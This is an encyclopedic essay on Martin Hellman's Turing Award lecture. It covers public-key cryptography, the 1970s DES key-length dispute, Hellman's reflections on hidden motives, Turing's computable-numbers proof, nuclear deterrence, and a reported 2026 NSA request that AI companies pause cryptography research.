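# Martin Hellman's Turing Award lecture "Cybersecurity, Nuclear Security, Alan Turing, and Illogical Logic"

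## The lecture, the work it honoured and the prize money

Martin Hellman, born in New York in 1945, is an American cryptographer and professor emeritus of electrical engineering at Stanford University. In 1976 he and Whitfield Diffie published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret over a line that anyone can overhear. Secure connections on the World Wide Web grew out of that idea. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave the two men its 2015 A.M. Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. According to the citation printed in Communications of the ACM, they received it for "inventing and promulgating" asymmetric public-key cryptography, including its use in digital signatures, and a practical method of key exchange.

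Martin Hellman gave his Turing Award lecture on 25 October 2016 in the Hofburg Palace in Vienna, as a keynote at ACM's conference on computer security, according to ACM CCS's *Keynotes & Invited Talks* (2016). His main interest for the previous 35 years had been the danger that nuclear deterrence will fail, and he used the hour to connect the two subjects. He had no time for the mathematics he most wanted to show, a proof by Alan Turing, and told the audience to wait for the written version. He described it as still to come in Williams (2017), *An Interview with Martin Hellman*, recorded in May 2017. It appeared in ACM's magazine in December 2017 as Hellman (2017), *Cybersecurity, Nuclear Security, Alan Turing, and Illogical Logic*. The article gives Turing's proof in full, changes a cost figure from the lecture, and leaves out what Hellman had told the Vienna audience about his prize money.

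Hellman argues in the lecture that the US government kept its 1970s encryption standard weak enough for the National Security Agency (NSA), its electronic intelligence service, to break. He thinks he was right to object in public, although he fooled himself about his reasons, and that matters improved once the two sides began to talk. In his view, nuclear deterrence needs an adversary rational enough to yield to American threats and an America irrational enough to ignore equal threats in return. He doubts that cyber-deterrence, the same idea applied to hacking, is any more logical. He found no sign that the government had ever studied how likely nuclear deterrence is to fail, and he judges the risk unacceptable based on his own rough analysis. By similar reasoning, he thinks someone may find a much faster method of factoring, which would break widely used encryption, and he calls for backup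 systems now. Turing's proof taught him how well a false assumption can hide in an argument that looks purely logical.

### How two strangers can share a secret

Before the 1970s, the sender and receiver of an enciphered message needed the same key, which somebody had to deliver beforehand by courier or registered mail. This was practical for an embassy but not for a shop with a million customers.

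Key exchange removes the need for a courier. In an example with small numbers, Alice and Bob publicly agree on a prime number, 17, and a base, 3.

1. Alice picks a secret number, 6. She raises 3 to the sixth power, which gives 729, divides by 17 and keeps only the remainder, 15. She sends 15 to Bob openly.
2. Bob picks a secret number, 7. He raises 3 to the seventh power, which gives 2,187, and the remainder is 11. He sends 11 to Alice openly.
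3. Alice raises Bob's 11 to her secret power: 11⁶ is 1,771,561, and the remainder is 8.
4. Bob raises Alice's 15 to his secret power: 15⁷ is 170,859,375, and the remainder is again 8.

Both now hold the number 8, which neither sent to the other. This works because each has in effect computed 3 to the power 6 × 7, and the order of the two secrets makes no difference. In an interview with Green (2016) in *Pearls of Wisdom from Martin Hellman*, Hellman compares this to two padlocks on one wide hasp, which can come off in either order.

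An eavesdropper has seen 17, 3, 15 and 11. To get further, she must find which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 17, a problem called the discrete logarithm. With a prime of 17, she needs at most sixteen tries. With a prime several hundred digits long, Alice and Bob still finish their calculations in a fraction of a second, but no published method lets an ordinary computer solve the eavesdropper's problem in a useful time.

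A shared key doesn't tell Alice that the person at the other end is Bob. For that she needs the broader idea of a public-key cryptosystem, in which each person has a pair of keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only his private key can decrypt it. Bob can also use the keys in the opposite order to sign a message digitally. He applies his private key, and anyone can check the result with his public key. CISAC, Stanford's security research centre, explains in *Stanford cryptography pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman win ACM A.M. Turing Award* that a forger can copy a written signature from a $1 cheque onto one for $1,000,000, whereas a digital signature is valid only for the message that Bob signed. Connections to web addresses that begin with "https" use these methods to set up a key and then, as the National Cryptologic Foundation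 (2016) explains, switch to conventional encryption for the traffic itself.

### Who invented it

In the lecture, Hellman gives generous credit to others, counting three groups that arrived at key exchange independently within a few years. Working in secret at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the earliest group, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, found variations of it in 1970, 1973 and 1974. Their work became public only when Britain declassified the documents years later. The GCHQ researchers did not think of digital signatures.

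Ralph Merkle was next, as a student at Berkeley in the autumn of 1974. He proposed the idea as a term project, but his professor steered him to a duller one because the description was "muddled terribly". Merkle dropped the course and kept working on the idea alone. He submitted a paper in August 1975, which an editor at first rejected after an expert reviewer complained that it was outside the mainstream of cryptography. The paper was published in April 1978, which makes Merkle look like a follower of Diffie and Hellman, although he had submitted his work before they submitted theirs.

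Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of either effort. They had been thinking about "trapdoor" ciphers for armies. The designer could break such a cipher if an enemy captured the equipment, but nobody else could. This idea led easily to the public-key cryptosystem, which they proposed, including signatures, in the spring of 1975. Hellman found the exchange procedure late one night in May 1976, and both ideas appeared that November in their paper "New Directions in Cryptography". He agrees with historians that the cryptosystem concept was Diffie's and the exchange algorithm his own, but he prefers not to divide the credit because each insight grew out of long joint work. They did not have a complete working cryptosystem. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman supplied one in April 1977 with RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring.

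Hellman calls the "Diffie-Hellman" key exchange "Diffie-Hellman-Merkle" because it puts Merkle's concept into practice, not the one that Diffie and Hellman had proposed. Merkle did not share the Turing Award, however. *A Matter of Agreement* (2016), a post on Richard Lipton's computer science blog, treats the omission as a puzzle because the three had shared the IEEE's Hamming Medal in 2010 and, with the RSA inventors, the first Kanellakis Award in 1996. The omission is also puzzling because key exchange is one of the two achievements in the citation, and by Hellman's own account the idea behind it was Merkle's.

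### The fight over 56 bits

Public-key methods let people establish a key, which a conventional cipher then uses to encrypt most of the data. In March 1975 the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS, now NIST) proposed one such cipher for the whole country, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM had designed it, and NSA staff took part in the project, as NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* records. The specification called for a key of 64 zeros and ones, but the algorithm's first step discarded eight of them, leaving 56.

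Diffie and Hellman thought a 56-bit key was too short. Such a key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 7 × 10¹⁶. They estimated that a chip made with 1975 technology could test a million keys a second, so a machine with a million such chips would test 10¹² a second and get through every key in about 20 hours. Hellman rounds this to a day in the lecture and puts the cost of finding each key at about $5,000.

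Hellman explained to Williams the $10,000 figure he had given in Vienna. A million chips at $10 each cost $10 million, and he and Diffie allowed another $10 million for circuit boards and power supplies. Spread over five years of daily searches, the $20 million comes to about $11,000 per search. The lower figure of $5,000 probably reflects that a search finds the key, on average, halfway through. Diffie and Hellman expected computing costs to fall tenfold every five years, which would reduce $5,000 in 1975 to $500 in 1980 and $50 in 1985. Even if their estimate had been ten times too low, the cost would have fallen to that level within five years. The eight missing bits would have made the search 256 times longer, an increase that falling costs would have taken about twelve years to offset.

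NBS answered that the critics' first rough estimate was wrong by a factor of 10,000, but its own experts' estimates were much closer to the critics'. A workshop reported in NBS (1976) used the design of a key-search machine as its test problem. NBS (1977) gives the resulting estimate of at least $72 million for a machine that would take about 20 hours per search. One participant at the later meeting guessed $200 million. These sums are four to ten times Diffie and Hellman's estimate of $20 million. The experts disagreed with the critics far more about whether anyone could build a working machine. They gave the project a low chance of success, and one put the completion date as late as 1990. They generally thought the key was adequate for money transfers and other economic data.

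A 56-bit key looked large to the NSA. In the early 1970s most commercial traffic was unencrypted, so the agency could read it for free, and most commercial ciphers in use were far easier to break than DES. Breaking a DES key for $5,000 was expensive by comparison. Hellman infers that the agency accepted this cost because keys were troublesome to deliver, so customers would keep each one for months. If a key lasts six months, breaking it costs less than $30 per day of use. Within a year, public-key cryptography undermined this calculation by letting people change keys as often as they liked. Breaking every key would cost $5,000 a day if keys changed daily, and more than $7 million a day if they changed every minute. This is Hellman's reconstruction of the agency's thinking, but it does explain how the NSA could consider 56 bits too large while Hellman considered it too small.

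Two NSA officials visited the critics and asked them to keep quiet, but the critics took the matter to the press and to Congress. They lost, and DES remained the official standard from 1977 until 2002, when the Advanced Encryption Standard, which uses keys of at least 128 bits, replaced it.

By then DES had been publicly broken. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, unveiled a machine built in less than a year for under $250,000. Its principal designer, according to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, was Paul Kocher, a former student of Hellman's. EFF reported that the machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a contest message in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. The message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys". Six months later, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*, the same machine and nearly 100,000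 personal computers found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

The cost of the 1998 machine doesn't bear out the 1975 estimate. Diffie and Hellman had allowed $20 for each million keys tested per second. The 1998 machine did this for just under $3, or about a twentieth of the old price after inflation, whereas a tenfold fall every five years would have cut it by a factor of about 40,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the 1998 budget went on one-off design work and chips cost more in small batches. Even so, they probably started from too low a price or expected it to fall too fast. They were still right about the decision NBS faced, because a national standard stays in use for decades and a small charity could break this one before it was retired. Diffie (1998), in his foreword to the book about the machine, expected people to go on using DES anyway, because they had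 spent so much on the equipment.

### What Hellman said he would do with the money

The Turing Award carried $1 million, mostly from Google, and Hellman's half was $500,000. He described his plans for the money at least five times in 2016, and his emphasis varied with the audience.

On 1 March, the day of the announcement, Hellman wrote on his nuclear risk blog that he and his wife Dorothie would use his share of the prize to "further our efforts to create a more peaceful ...", which he said requires ending the threat from nuclear weapons. Their first step would be to draw attention to a book they were writing, *A New Map for Relationships: Creating True Love at Home & Peace on the Planet*. The Associated Press reported the same day that the money would pay for publishing the book (Fowler, 2016, *$1M Turing Award winners advocate for encryption*). Two weeks later, SecureWorld (2016) quoted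 the broader purpose but did not mention using the money for the book. Hellman told Green that "most of it or all of it" would go into promoting the book and its ideas. In Vienna that October, he again named peace and sustainability as the purpose and the book as the first and perhaps the only focus (Hellman, *Keynote by Martin Hellman at CCS 2016*).

These statements are more consistent than they seem, because the book was a means of promoting peace. Hellman explained in the blog post that few people take an interest in nuclear weapons while many want a better marriage, and that the couple believed the same changes in behaviour help with both. The book therefore combines their own story with chapters on international conflicts, including North Korea, Iran and the American wars in the Middle East, according to CISAC's *Scholar examines principles that bring peace*. Hellman said he intended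 to spend the money on the couple's own project, and did not promise grants to disarmament groups.

The December 2017 article mentions the book several times but never the prize money, so it is not a source for the promise Hellman made to the Vienna audience.

Whether he kept to the plan is harder to establish, because no public account of the spending has come to light, but the available evidence fits. The couple published the book themselves, according to Dark Reading's *Martin and Dorothie Hellman on Love, Crypto & Saving the World*, so the costs would have fallen on them. They also put a free copy online, which is consistent with wanting readers more than royalties. Hellman later told Communications of the ACM that the award had made it possible "to sustain our work" on a more peaceful world. He may have meant the money, the attention the award brought, or both.

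## Hidden motives and the duties of people who build technology

Hellman still thinks he was right to fight over DES, but he no longer trusts how he made that decision. One of three "key insights" printed at the head of the lecture is that people making ethical decisions must guard against fooling themselves about their real motives. Hellman bases this warning on his own conduct in January 1976.

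### "Run with it"

*Interview with Martin Hellman* (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014) gives a fuller account of that month. Hellman and Diffie had spent about half a year sending NBS technical objections to the 56-bit key. People on standards committees at the IEEE, the engineering society that published their papers, told Hellman that his problem was political and that he would need newspapers and Congress. Paul Baran, an engineer who helped invent packet switching, which the internet runs on, then put DES on the agenda of a small meeting he was holding in California. Two NSA officials asked to attend. Hellman was glad to have them, because until then he had been fighting the agency only indirectly.

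The officials told Hellman that he was wrong about the key but would do "grave harm to national security" if he kept talking. He could not make sense of this, since a mistaken complaint would have done little harm. He took them to mean that he was right, and one of the officials later more or less admitted it.

At home one night soon afterwards, Hellman tried to work out the right thing to do. The United States was the world's most computerised country and had the most to lose from weak encryption, while the Soviet Union had little to lose and much to gain. The Watergate scandal had just shown that officials could misuse claims of national security. Then he had another thought: forget right and wrong, "you have a tiger by the tail", and "run with it!" At the time, he believed he had dismissed this thought and decided on the merits.

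Hellman changed his mind in the summer of 1981, at a week-long seminar he attended while trying to save his marriage. The group watched *The Day After Trinity*, a documentary about the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thought he recognised himself in them, because he too had decided what he wanted to do and then found reasons for it.

The lecture tells this as a story, but it contains an argument with four premises:

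1. A strong motive can drive a decision without the person noticing, especially if the motive is one he would be ashamed to admit. Hellman calls this a shadow motivation.
2. Reasons that he finds afterwards feel to him like the cause of the decision.
3. If he turns out to be right, he is right by luck, because the reasons did not steer him.
4. Where a mistake could kill a great many people, luck is not good enough.

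It follows that anyone facing such a decision should examine his motives as well as his arguments.

### What the bomb scientists said

The evidence about the Manhattan Project is in the Hellmans' book, *A New Map for Relationships*, rather than in the lecture. The book describes a documentary in which an interviewer asks several of the project's scientists why they joined. They all become animated as they answer that Germany had discovered fission and that they had to get the bomb before the Nazis did. When the interviewer later asks why they carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945, they become quiet, even defensive.

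Hellman attributes this to a second motive that they could not admit to themselves. He imagines that his own might have been to find out whether a boy who had been bullied could become a war hero, and whether his brain was "powerful enough to destroy a city".

The physicist Robert Wilson explains it differently in the film. He says he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany fell, and he can't understand why he didn't. But the idea "simply was not in the air", and he and his colleagues worked as if somebody had programmed them. Wilson is describing momentum in a group where nobody raised the question of stopping, and he doesn't mention a wish to prove himself. Momentum also explains the scientists' puzzlement at least as well as a hidden motive does, because if they never decided to continue, they would have no reason to give for continuing.

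Another weakness of Hellman's reading is that it is hard to see what a scientist could say to clear himself if his failure to explain himself counts as a sign of a shameful motive. But Hellman presents the idea as a belief, and he told Corrigan-Gibbs that he couldn't be "100 percent certain" about the scientists, only about himself.

The practical lesson also applies on Wilson's account, though in a different form. If the scientists kept working because of momentum, they needed a rule to stop and reconsider the project once its stated purpose was gone, rather than soul-searching.

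### Was Hellman only lucky?

Hellman's own case is better evidence because he remembers the motive, but it is an odd example of a hidden one. He acknowledges in the lecture that a normally unconscious thought had "managed to bubble to the surface", so he was aware of the motive but not of how much it influenced him. The extent of that influence is hard for anyone to judge five years later.

His memory of the reasons he weighed also varies. The lecture stresses the national advantage, while *A New Map for Relationships* stresses people's privacy and the danger of government spying. In a later talk reported by Fordham University, he said the NSA was an interested party and should not set the level of security alone. These reasons are compatible, and he may have had all of them in mind at the time. But he may also have added some of them in hindsight, and the bad motives as well. By 1981 he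 was at a seminar devoted to self-examination and had come to think of his younger self as self-righteous.

The order of events is in Hellman's favour. According to the book, the NSA officials came because the agency had learned that he and Diffie were preparing to go public, so he had already started on that course when he sat down to consider whether it was right.

A decision can be sound whatever the motive behind it. Hellman's motives had no bearing on the arguments against a 56-bit key or on the machine that broke DES in 1998. He accepts this, and told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would still have published, but "with a better spirit". In the 1970s he magnified every argument on his own side and tried to discredit the agency's arguments even when they were valid. Today he would set out both sides and let people decide.

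He also said that nothing the NSA could have told him then would have stopped him, because he was "too ego-involved". This is the best support for what he said about luck, since it means he would have gone ahead even if the agency had been right.

The lecture's phrase "sheer luck" still seems too strong. A cryptographer who wants to be famous has a reason to get his mathematics right, since other experts will check it. This ambition gave Hellman some protection against error. It would have given the bomb scientists much less, because a successful test showed that their physics was correct, but not whether they should have built the weapon.

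### Letting someone else decide

Hellman says that he vowed never to fool himself again and that keeping the vow was "tricky". He refers readers to the book for an example, but gives no method for detecting self-deception in the lecture.

Hellman's example is a patent dispute. Stanford owned the patents on public-key cryptography, and RSA Data Security, the company founded by the inventors of RSA, refused to pay royalties on them. Some years later, a start-up called Cylink asked Hellman to help it get an exclusive licence from Stanford so that it could take on RSA. He thought this made business sense, but he was so angry with RSA that he couldn't be sure. His wife asked whether Niels Reimers, Stanford's director of technology licensing, shared his business interests and his anger. Reimers shared only the interests, so she suggested letting him decide, and he chose Cylink.

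The method is sensible and takes little effort, but it requires a person to suspect himself, and in 1976 Hellman thought he had already dealt with the devil on his shoulder. It also requires an adviser who, like Reimers, shares the goal and has no stake in the quarrel. Reimers had even spent a year helping MIT, where RSA's founders worked, set up its own licensing office. Hellman would have had more trouble finding such a person in January 1976, because Diffie was in the fight himself and the NSA was the opponent.

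### "Get curious, not furious"

Hellman first describes what happened when the two sides of the quarrel did not talk. His remedy is to "get curious, not furious", which means finding out why an opponent holds a view before trying to defeat it.

On 7 July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the IEEE that it was breaking the law by publishing Hellman's papers. US arms-export rules then treated anything cryptographic as an implement of war. Exporting technical data about cryptography required a licence, and publishing it in a journal with foreign readers counted as export. The IEEE replied that it knew the rules and that the author and his university were responsible for obtaining any approval.

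Hellman took the letter to John Schwartz, Stanford's general counsel. Schwartz thought publication was legal but warned that the government might disagree. In that case, Stanford would pay the reasonable costs of Hellman's defence, but Hellman would have to serve any prison sentence himself. Schwartz also advised against letting two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, present joint papers at a conference that year, because a long court case could end a career that had barely started. Both students still wanted to speak, but they changed their minds because their parents were afraid. Hellman presented each paper himself, with its student co-author standing beside him, and told the audience to treat the words as the student's own.

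In 1978 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, asked to visit Hellman. He said he had come against the advice of every other senior person at the agency, and that it was nice to see Hellman didn't have horns. Hellman admitted that he had cast himself as Luke Skywalker and the NSA as Darth Vader. The two men slowly became friends.

Hellman and Inman's conversations did not end the conflict. Inman wanted Congress to make cryptography "born classified", or secret from the moment someone thinks of it, as some nuclear research already was under US law. Hellman told him that a court might strike down such a law. Even if it survived, as Hellman recalled to Corrigan-Gibbs, angry academics would give a hundred talks about each result before submitting it for publication, so the agency needed researchers to want to help. This argument appealed to the NSA's own interests, and Hellman could hardly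 have made it while he regarded the agency as a villain.

### Did talking loosen the export rules?

Hellman says the "real break" came in the mid-1990s, when Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to study encryption policy. He sat on the committee with members from law enforcement, national security, industry, health care and privacy groups. They unanimously agreed that the government should relax its export limits on encryption considerably, which it did soon afterwards.

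Before joining, Hellman tried an exercise that, unlike the Reimers method, doesn't require a second person. As he told Corrigan-Gibbs, he imagined that he alone had the power to set the export rules. He immediately became more worried about terrorists and criminals, because he could no longer leave that worry to the NSA and the FBI. He still favoured freer export, but he now felt the force of the opposing case.

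The events described in the lecture may also have had causes other than talking. Some 17 years passed between Inman's visit and the study, so friendship between leading figures was clearly not enough. During that time, a market for encryption had grown. By Hellman's account, RSA Data Security licensed its technology to Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, for one per cent of the company, which then went public at a huge valuation. Firms selling software around the world stood to lose sales if they could not export strong encryption with it, and industry had seats on the committee. Talking probably explains why such a mixed group agreed, but commercial pressure is the likelier reason that Congress wanted a study and that the government acted on it.

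Inman's change of mind raises the same difficulty. In 2014 Corrigan-Gibbs asked him whether he would again try to suppress the Stanford work. Inman replied that he would instead have wanted to know how quickly encryption could become widely available. He may have been more willing to reach that conclusion because he had come to know Hellman, but the reason he gave was the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet, which better encryption might have prevented.

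### What technologists owe

In the lecture, Hellman asks people to guard against self-deception when they make ethical decisions. He ends by asking what the point of elegant algorithms is if nobody is around in 100 years to use them. He doesn't say that engineers should refuse certain work, seek outside approval or publish what they know.

Hellman has been more direct elsewhere. In a 2014 interview published by Columbia University's K1 Project (2016), he said technology had given people "god-like physical power" without the maturity to match. When Corrigan-Gibbs asked whether he would help secure the launch systems of nuclear missiles, Hellman said no, because plenty of others could do that job as well as he could and very few people were working on the risk of nuclear war.

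The Fordham University talk, given in about 2018, comes closest to a code of conduct. Hellman told the students to stay vigilant, take outside advice, work on their anger towards others, practise ethics daily so that they would be ready for a big decision, and remember that ethical standards change. He pointed out that Thomas Jefferson would have thought himself highly ethical while owning slaves, and asked the students what made them sure there was nothing today they "shouldn't be working on". He also said the rise of AI and drone warfare made the subject particularly relevant to computer science students.

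His later remarks on AI are brief. In a 2024 interview with the magazine InfoWorld, excerpted in Slashdot's *Cryptography Guru Martin Hellman Urges International Cooperation on AI, Security*, he asked how anyone could keep AI from doing harm while governments were adding it to their weapons. He called for more international cooperation, treating AI more as a problem between governments than as a matter for the engineer's conscience. Daniel (2026), in *The Man Who Helped Secure the Internet Is Rethinking Risk*, recounts a conversation published that September in which Hellman kept returning to power, deterrence, trust and cooperation. The article's remarks about increasingly autonomous AI are Daniel's own, so they are weak evidence of Hellman's views on it.

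### The NSA asks again

In December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request by 4 December. Two days later VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had agreed.

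The companies had privately told the government that their unreleased models were finding weaknesses in widely used encryption. VandeHei writes that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and build on it. On that view, every new result is a risk until people have replaced the encryption it threatens, and a pause limits how much there is to steal.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award three years before Hellman and Diffie, accepts part of this. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and calls careful disclosure essential. But Goldwasser distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She argues that confidence in encryption comes from decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical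 findings will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

The disagreement is largely about how rivals would get the same results. A pause could help a good deal if they are well behind and theft is their quickest route, but if they are close to finding the results unaided, it would cause little delay and deprive defenders of warning. Outsiders can't easily judge which is true, because the evidence is secret.

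In 2026, as in January 1976, the NSA appealed to national security and worried about researchers it did not control. But in 1976 it wanted to keep a weak standard in use, while critics wanted to tell the public that the standard was weak. In 2026 the agency itself issued a public warning and urged users to move to stronger encryption. It asked the companies to stop looking, which is closer to what Inman wanted from his "born classified" law than to what the two officials asked of Hellman.

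The companies are also voluntarily keeping their methods secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) says the two firms promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and will not publish how they made them. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. However, they do not announce a pause, and they cite Goldwasser to defend continued research.

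Twelve years earlier, Hellman had supported secrecy in such a case. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if someone found a really fast method of factoring, it would be "unethical to just publish" it, because that would expose everybody's information. This is consistent with his conduct over DES, since anyone could work out that a 56-bit key was short, and an attacker who knew it still had to build a machine costing millions. A new mathematical shortcut would give an attacker much more of what they needed. Hellman thought the finder should eventually publish, after giving those affected time to change their systems, but when Corrigan-Gibbs pointed out how many people that would involve, he admitted he had "no good answer".

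Hellman's warning about motives applies to everyone in the 2026 dispute. An AI company gains prestige from a model that can find flaws in the world's encryption, and has commercial reasons to keep improving the model. The NSA benefits from knowing about weaknesses that others don't. The two sides did talk from the summer onwards, apparently to good effect, but only in private. The committee that Hellman credits with settling the export question in the 1990s also had members who spoke for privacy and health care.

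## Hidden assumptions in logic: Turing's proof and nuclear deterrence

People can examine their motives honestly and still reason their way to a bad conclusion. Hellman uses "illogical logic" to mean the misuse of logic by people who think they are highly logical. His first example is himself at nineteen, when he listed among his faults a habit of arguing emotional questions on rational grounds, as he recalls in *A New Map for Relationships*, the book he wrote with his wife. He then describes a graduate mathematics course at Stanford that made him feel he was having a mental breakdown, before turning to his main example, nuclear strategy. In the book he attributes the shock of the course to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In the lecture he adds Turing's proof, which he and his wife had thought too complicated for the book's general readers.

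### Listing the infinite

The course dealt with the sizes of infinite sets. A set is countable if its members can be put in a list where each one appears after finitely many steps. The whole numbers are countable, even with the negatives included: 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, … The positive fractions are countable too, although infinitely many of them lie between any two. They can be listed in groups by the sum of numerator and denominator: 1/1; then 1/2, 2/1; then 1/3, 2/2, 3/1; then 1/4, 2/3, 3/2, 4/1; and so on. Every group is finite, so every fraction has a place in the list. For example, 2/3 is eighth.

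The real numbers, which include endless decimals such as π, do not fit into any list. Georg Cantor proved this with what mathematicians call the diagonal argument. Suppose somebody claims to have listed them all, and write each one in binary, with only 0s and 1s after the point:

- R₁ = 0.**1**011…
- R₂ = 0.0**1**00…
- R₃ = 0.11**1**0…
- R₄ = 0.001**0**…

The digits down the diagonal begin 1, 1, 1, 0. Changing each digit to its opposite gives a new number that begins 0.0001. This number differs from R₁ in the first place, from R₂ in the second, and so on, so it is not on the list. The same method produces a missing number for any other list.

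The version Hellman prints has a small gap. In binary, 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, just as 0.999… equals 1 in decimals. If R₁ is 0.1000… and all the later diagonal digits are 0, the recipe produces 0.0111…, which is R₁ again. An easy fix is to use decimals and write a 4 wherever the diagonal digit is 5 and a 5 everywhere else. A number made only of 4s and 5s has just one decimal form, so it cannot be on the list in another form.

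### A list that no program can write

A computable number is one whose digits a finite program can print, as many as anyone wants. π is computable, and so is every fraction. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, introduced the idea, stated that these numbers are countable, and then examined an argument that seems to prove the opposite. It runs like this:

1. A program is a finite string of 0s and 1s, so all programs fit into a list: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on.
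2. Cross out every program that gets stuck and stops producing digits. The programs that remain give a list of all the computable numbers.
3. Now write a program that works out the first digit of the first number on this list, the second digit of the second, and so on, and prints the opposite digit each time.
4. The output is a computable number, so it must be somewhere on the list, say in place *k*. But then its *k*th digit is the opposite of itself.

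Turing shows the contradiction algebraically. If the *k*th digit is *d*, then 1 − *d* = *d*, so 1 = 2*d*, which would make 1 an even number.

Unlike the list in Cantor's proof, this one exists, because step 2 describes it exactly. The mistake is in step 3, which assumes that a program can work through the list. To do so, it would have to determine which programs to cross out. It can't do that by waiting, because a program that has printed nothing for a million years may still print its next digit.

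The contradiction already shows that no program can do the crossing out. Turing worried that so quick a proof would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave another. Suppose a checking program could tell which programs print for ever. We could then build a machine that goes through all programs in order, checks each one, and prints the first digit of the first to pass, the second digit of the second, and so on, this time unchanged. The machine always moves on to the next program, so it prints for ever and the checker has to pass it. But the machine eventually comes to its own program. If that program is the *k*th to pass, the machine's only instruction for finding its *k*th digit is to work out its own *k*th digit, so it gets stuck. The checker was therefore wrong to pass it, which means no such checker can exist.

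### Cantor and Gödel

Hellman was dumbfounded that such a small assumption could hide in a proof. He asked himself whether Cantor's argument might have a similar flaw, and he says in the lecture, "I still wonder about that".

Turing's example gives Hellman no reason to doubt Cantor's proof. The false argument depends on the diagonal number being computable, because otherwise it wouldn't belong on the list. Cantor's proof requires only that the diagonal number be real, and any endless string of digits defines a real number, whether or not a program can print it. Hellman says that only God knows the list of computable numbers, but Cantor's proof would work just as well on a list of reals that only God knew, because it doesn't depend on where the list comes from.

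Cantor's proof does depend on assumptions. Bauer and Hanson (2024), in *The Countable Reals*, construct a mathematical universe in which the real numbers, under one standard definition, are countable. To do this, they give up the rule that every statement is either true or false, and a principle that allows infinitely many choices in a row. The diagonal argument uses the true-or-false rule when it assumes that every real number has a definite digit in each place. Cantor's result still holds in ordinary mathematics.

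Hellman overstates Gödel's theorem. In the book he writes that Gödel proved that "logic can't prove everything that's true". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, this is a common misunderstanding. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a machine to check every proof. If such a system is consistent and can express a certain amount of arithmetic, its language contains a statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove. A different system can prove that statement, if only by adopting it as an axiom, but there will be other statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Some systems can prove or disprove every statement in their language. Alfred Tarski showed this for elementary Euclidean geometry, and it is also true of arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

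Hellman's description of logic as "literally incomplete" is also wrong. Gödel proved in his 1929 dissertation that first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, is complete, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises can be proved from them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kurt Gödel*). The incompleteness he found two years later is a property of the axioms of arithmetic.

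An Encyclopedia.com article, also called *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, offers a kinder reading, taking the result to show that deduction from axioms cannot be the whole of mathematical understanding. That is fair, but it concerns only mathematics. Hellman's broader conclusion, that logic is only one way of knowing about the world, is probably true for a much older reason. Logic leads from premises to conclusions, and people have to get their premises about marriage or nuclear weapons from somewhere else.

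The comparison is still useful as an analogy. Every step of the false argument looked sound, and the error was in the seemingly harmless word "compute". Hellman could tell that something was wrong because he had already seen a separate proof that the computable numbers are countable. Strategists have no such proof and may learn that a premise was false only when a war starts, so they have to write down their premises and test them one at a time.

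### Who has to be irrational?

Hellman objects to nuclear deterrence mainly because it needs a rational adversary and an irrational America. As evidence he quotes *Essentials of Post-Cold War Deterrence* (1995), which the Strategic Advisory Group wrote for US Strategic Command, the command that runs the country's nuclear forces. The advisers wanted "the national persona we project to all adversaries" to include the possibility that America would turn "irrational and vindictive" if its vital interests were "attacked". In the lecture Hellman misquotes "attacked" as "threatened", which makes the country sound quicker to lash out. He quotes the word correctly in the book and in a letter to Inference (2018).

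The context matters more than the slip. According to Nukestrat's *SAG Study*, the work began in 1993, when General Lee Butler, then head of Strategic Command, asked what would deter a regional power. The paper is explicitly about countries other than the former Soviet Union, and one of its cases is Iraq in 1991. The United States could have devastated Iraq without being devastated in return, so looking irrational was only a way to frighten Saddam Hussein. The advisers also reject the other half of Hellman's premise, saying that deterrence never strictly required rational adversaries and giving Stalin as their example.

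They do support him on one point. They thought a reputation for coolness weakens a threat, and they insisted that the United States carry out its threats if deterrence fails, so the persona was more than a bluff. Weiner recounts in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* that Butler himself called deterrence a "false god" after leaving office.

Hellman's premise is also too broad. If the United States and Russia each want only to avoid attack, each can deter the other with nuclear threats. Both can be perfectly rational, and neither has to ignore a threat. The problem arises when a state uses nuclear threats to protect something worth less than its own survival. Arms Control Wonk (2017) traces much early American thinking on the subject to West Berlin, which NATO could not hold by conventional means and could not defend with nuclear weapons without inviting national suicide.

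In this hypothetical example, a defender wants to stop a challenger from taking such a city. The numbers below are invented, and only their rough proportions matter.

| Outcome | Defender | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger leaves the city alone | 0 | 0 |
| The challenger takes it and the defender gives way | −10 | +5 |
| Nuclear war | −1,000 | −1,000 |

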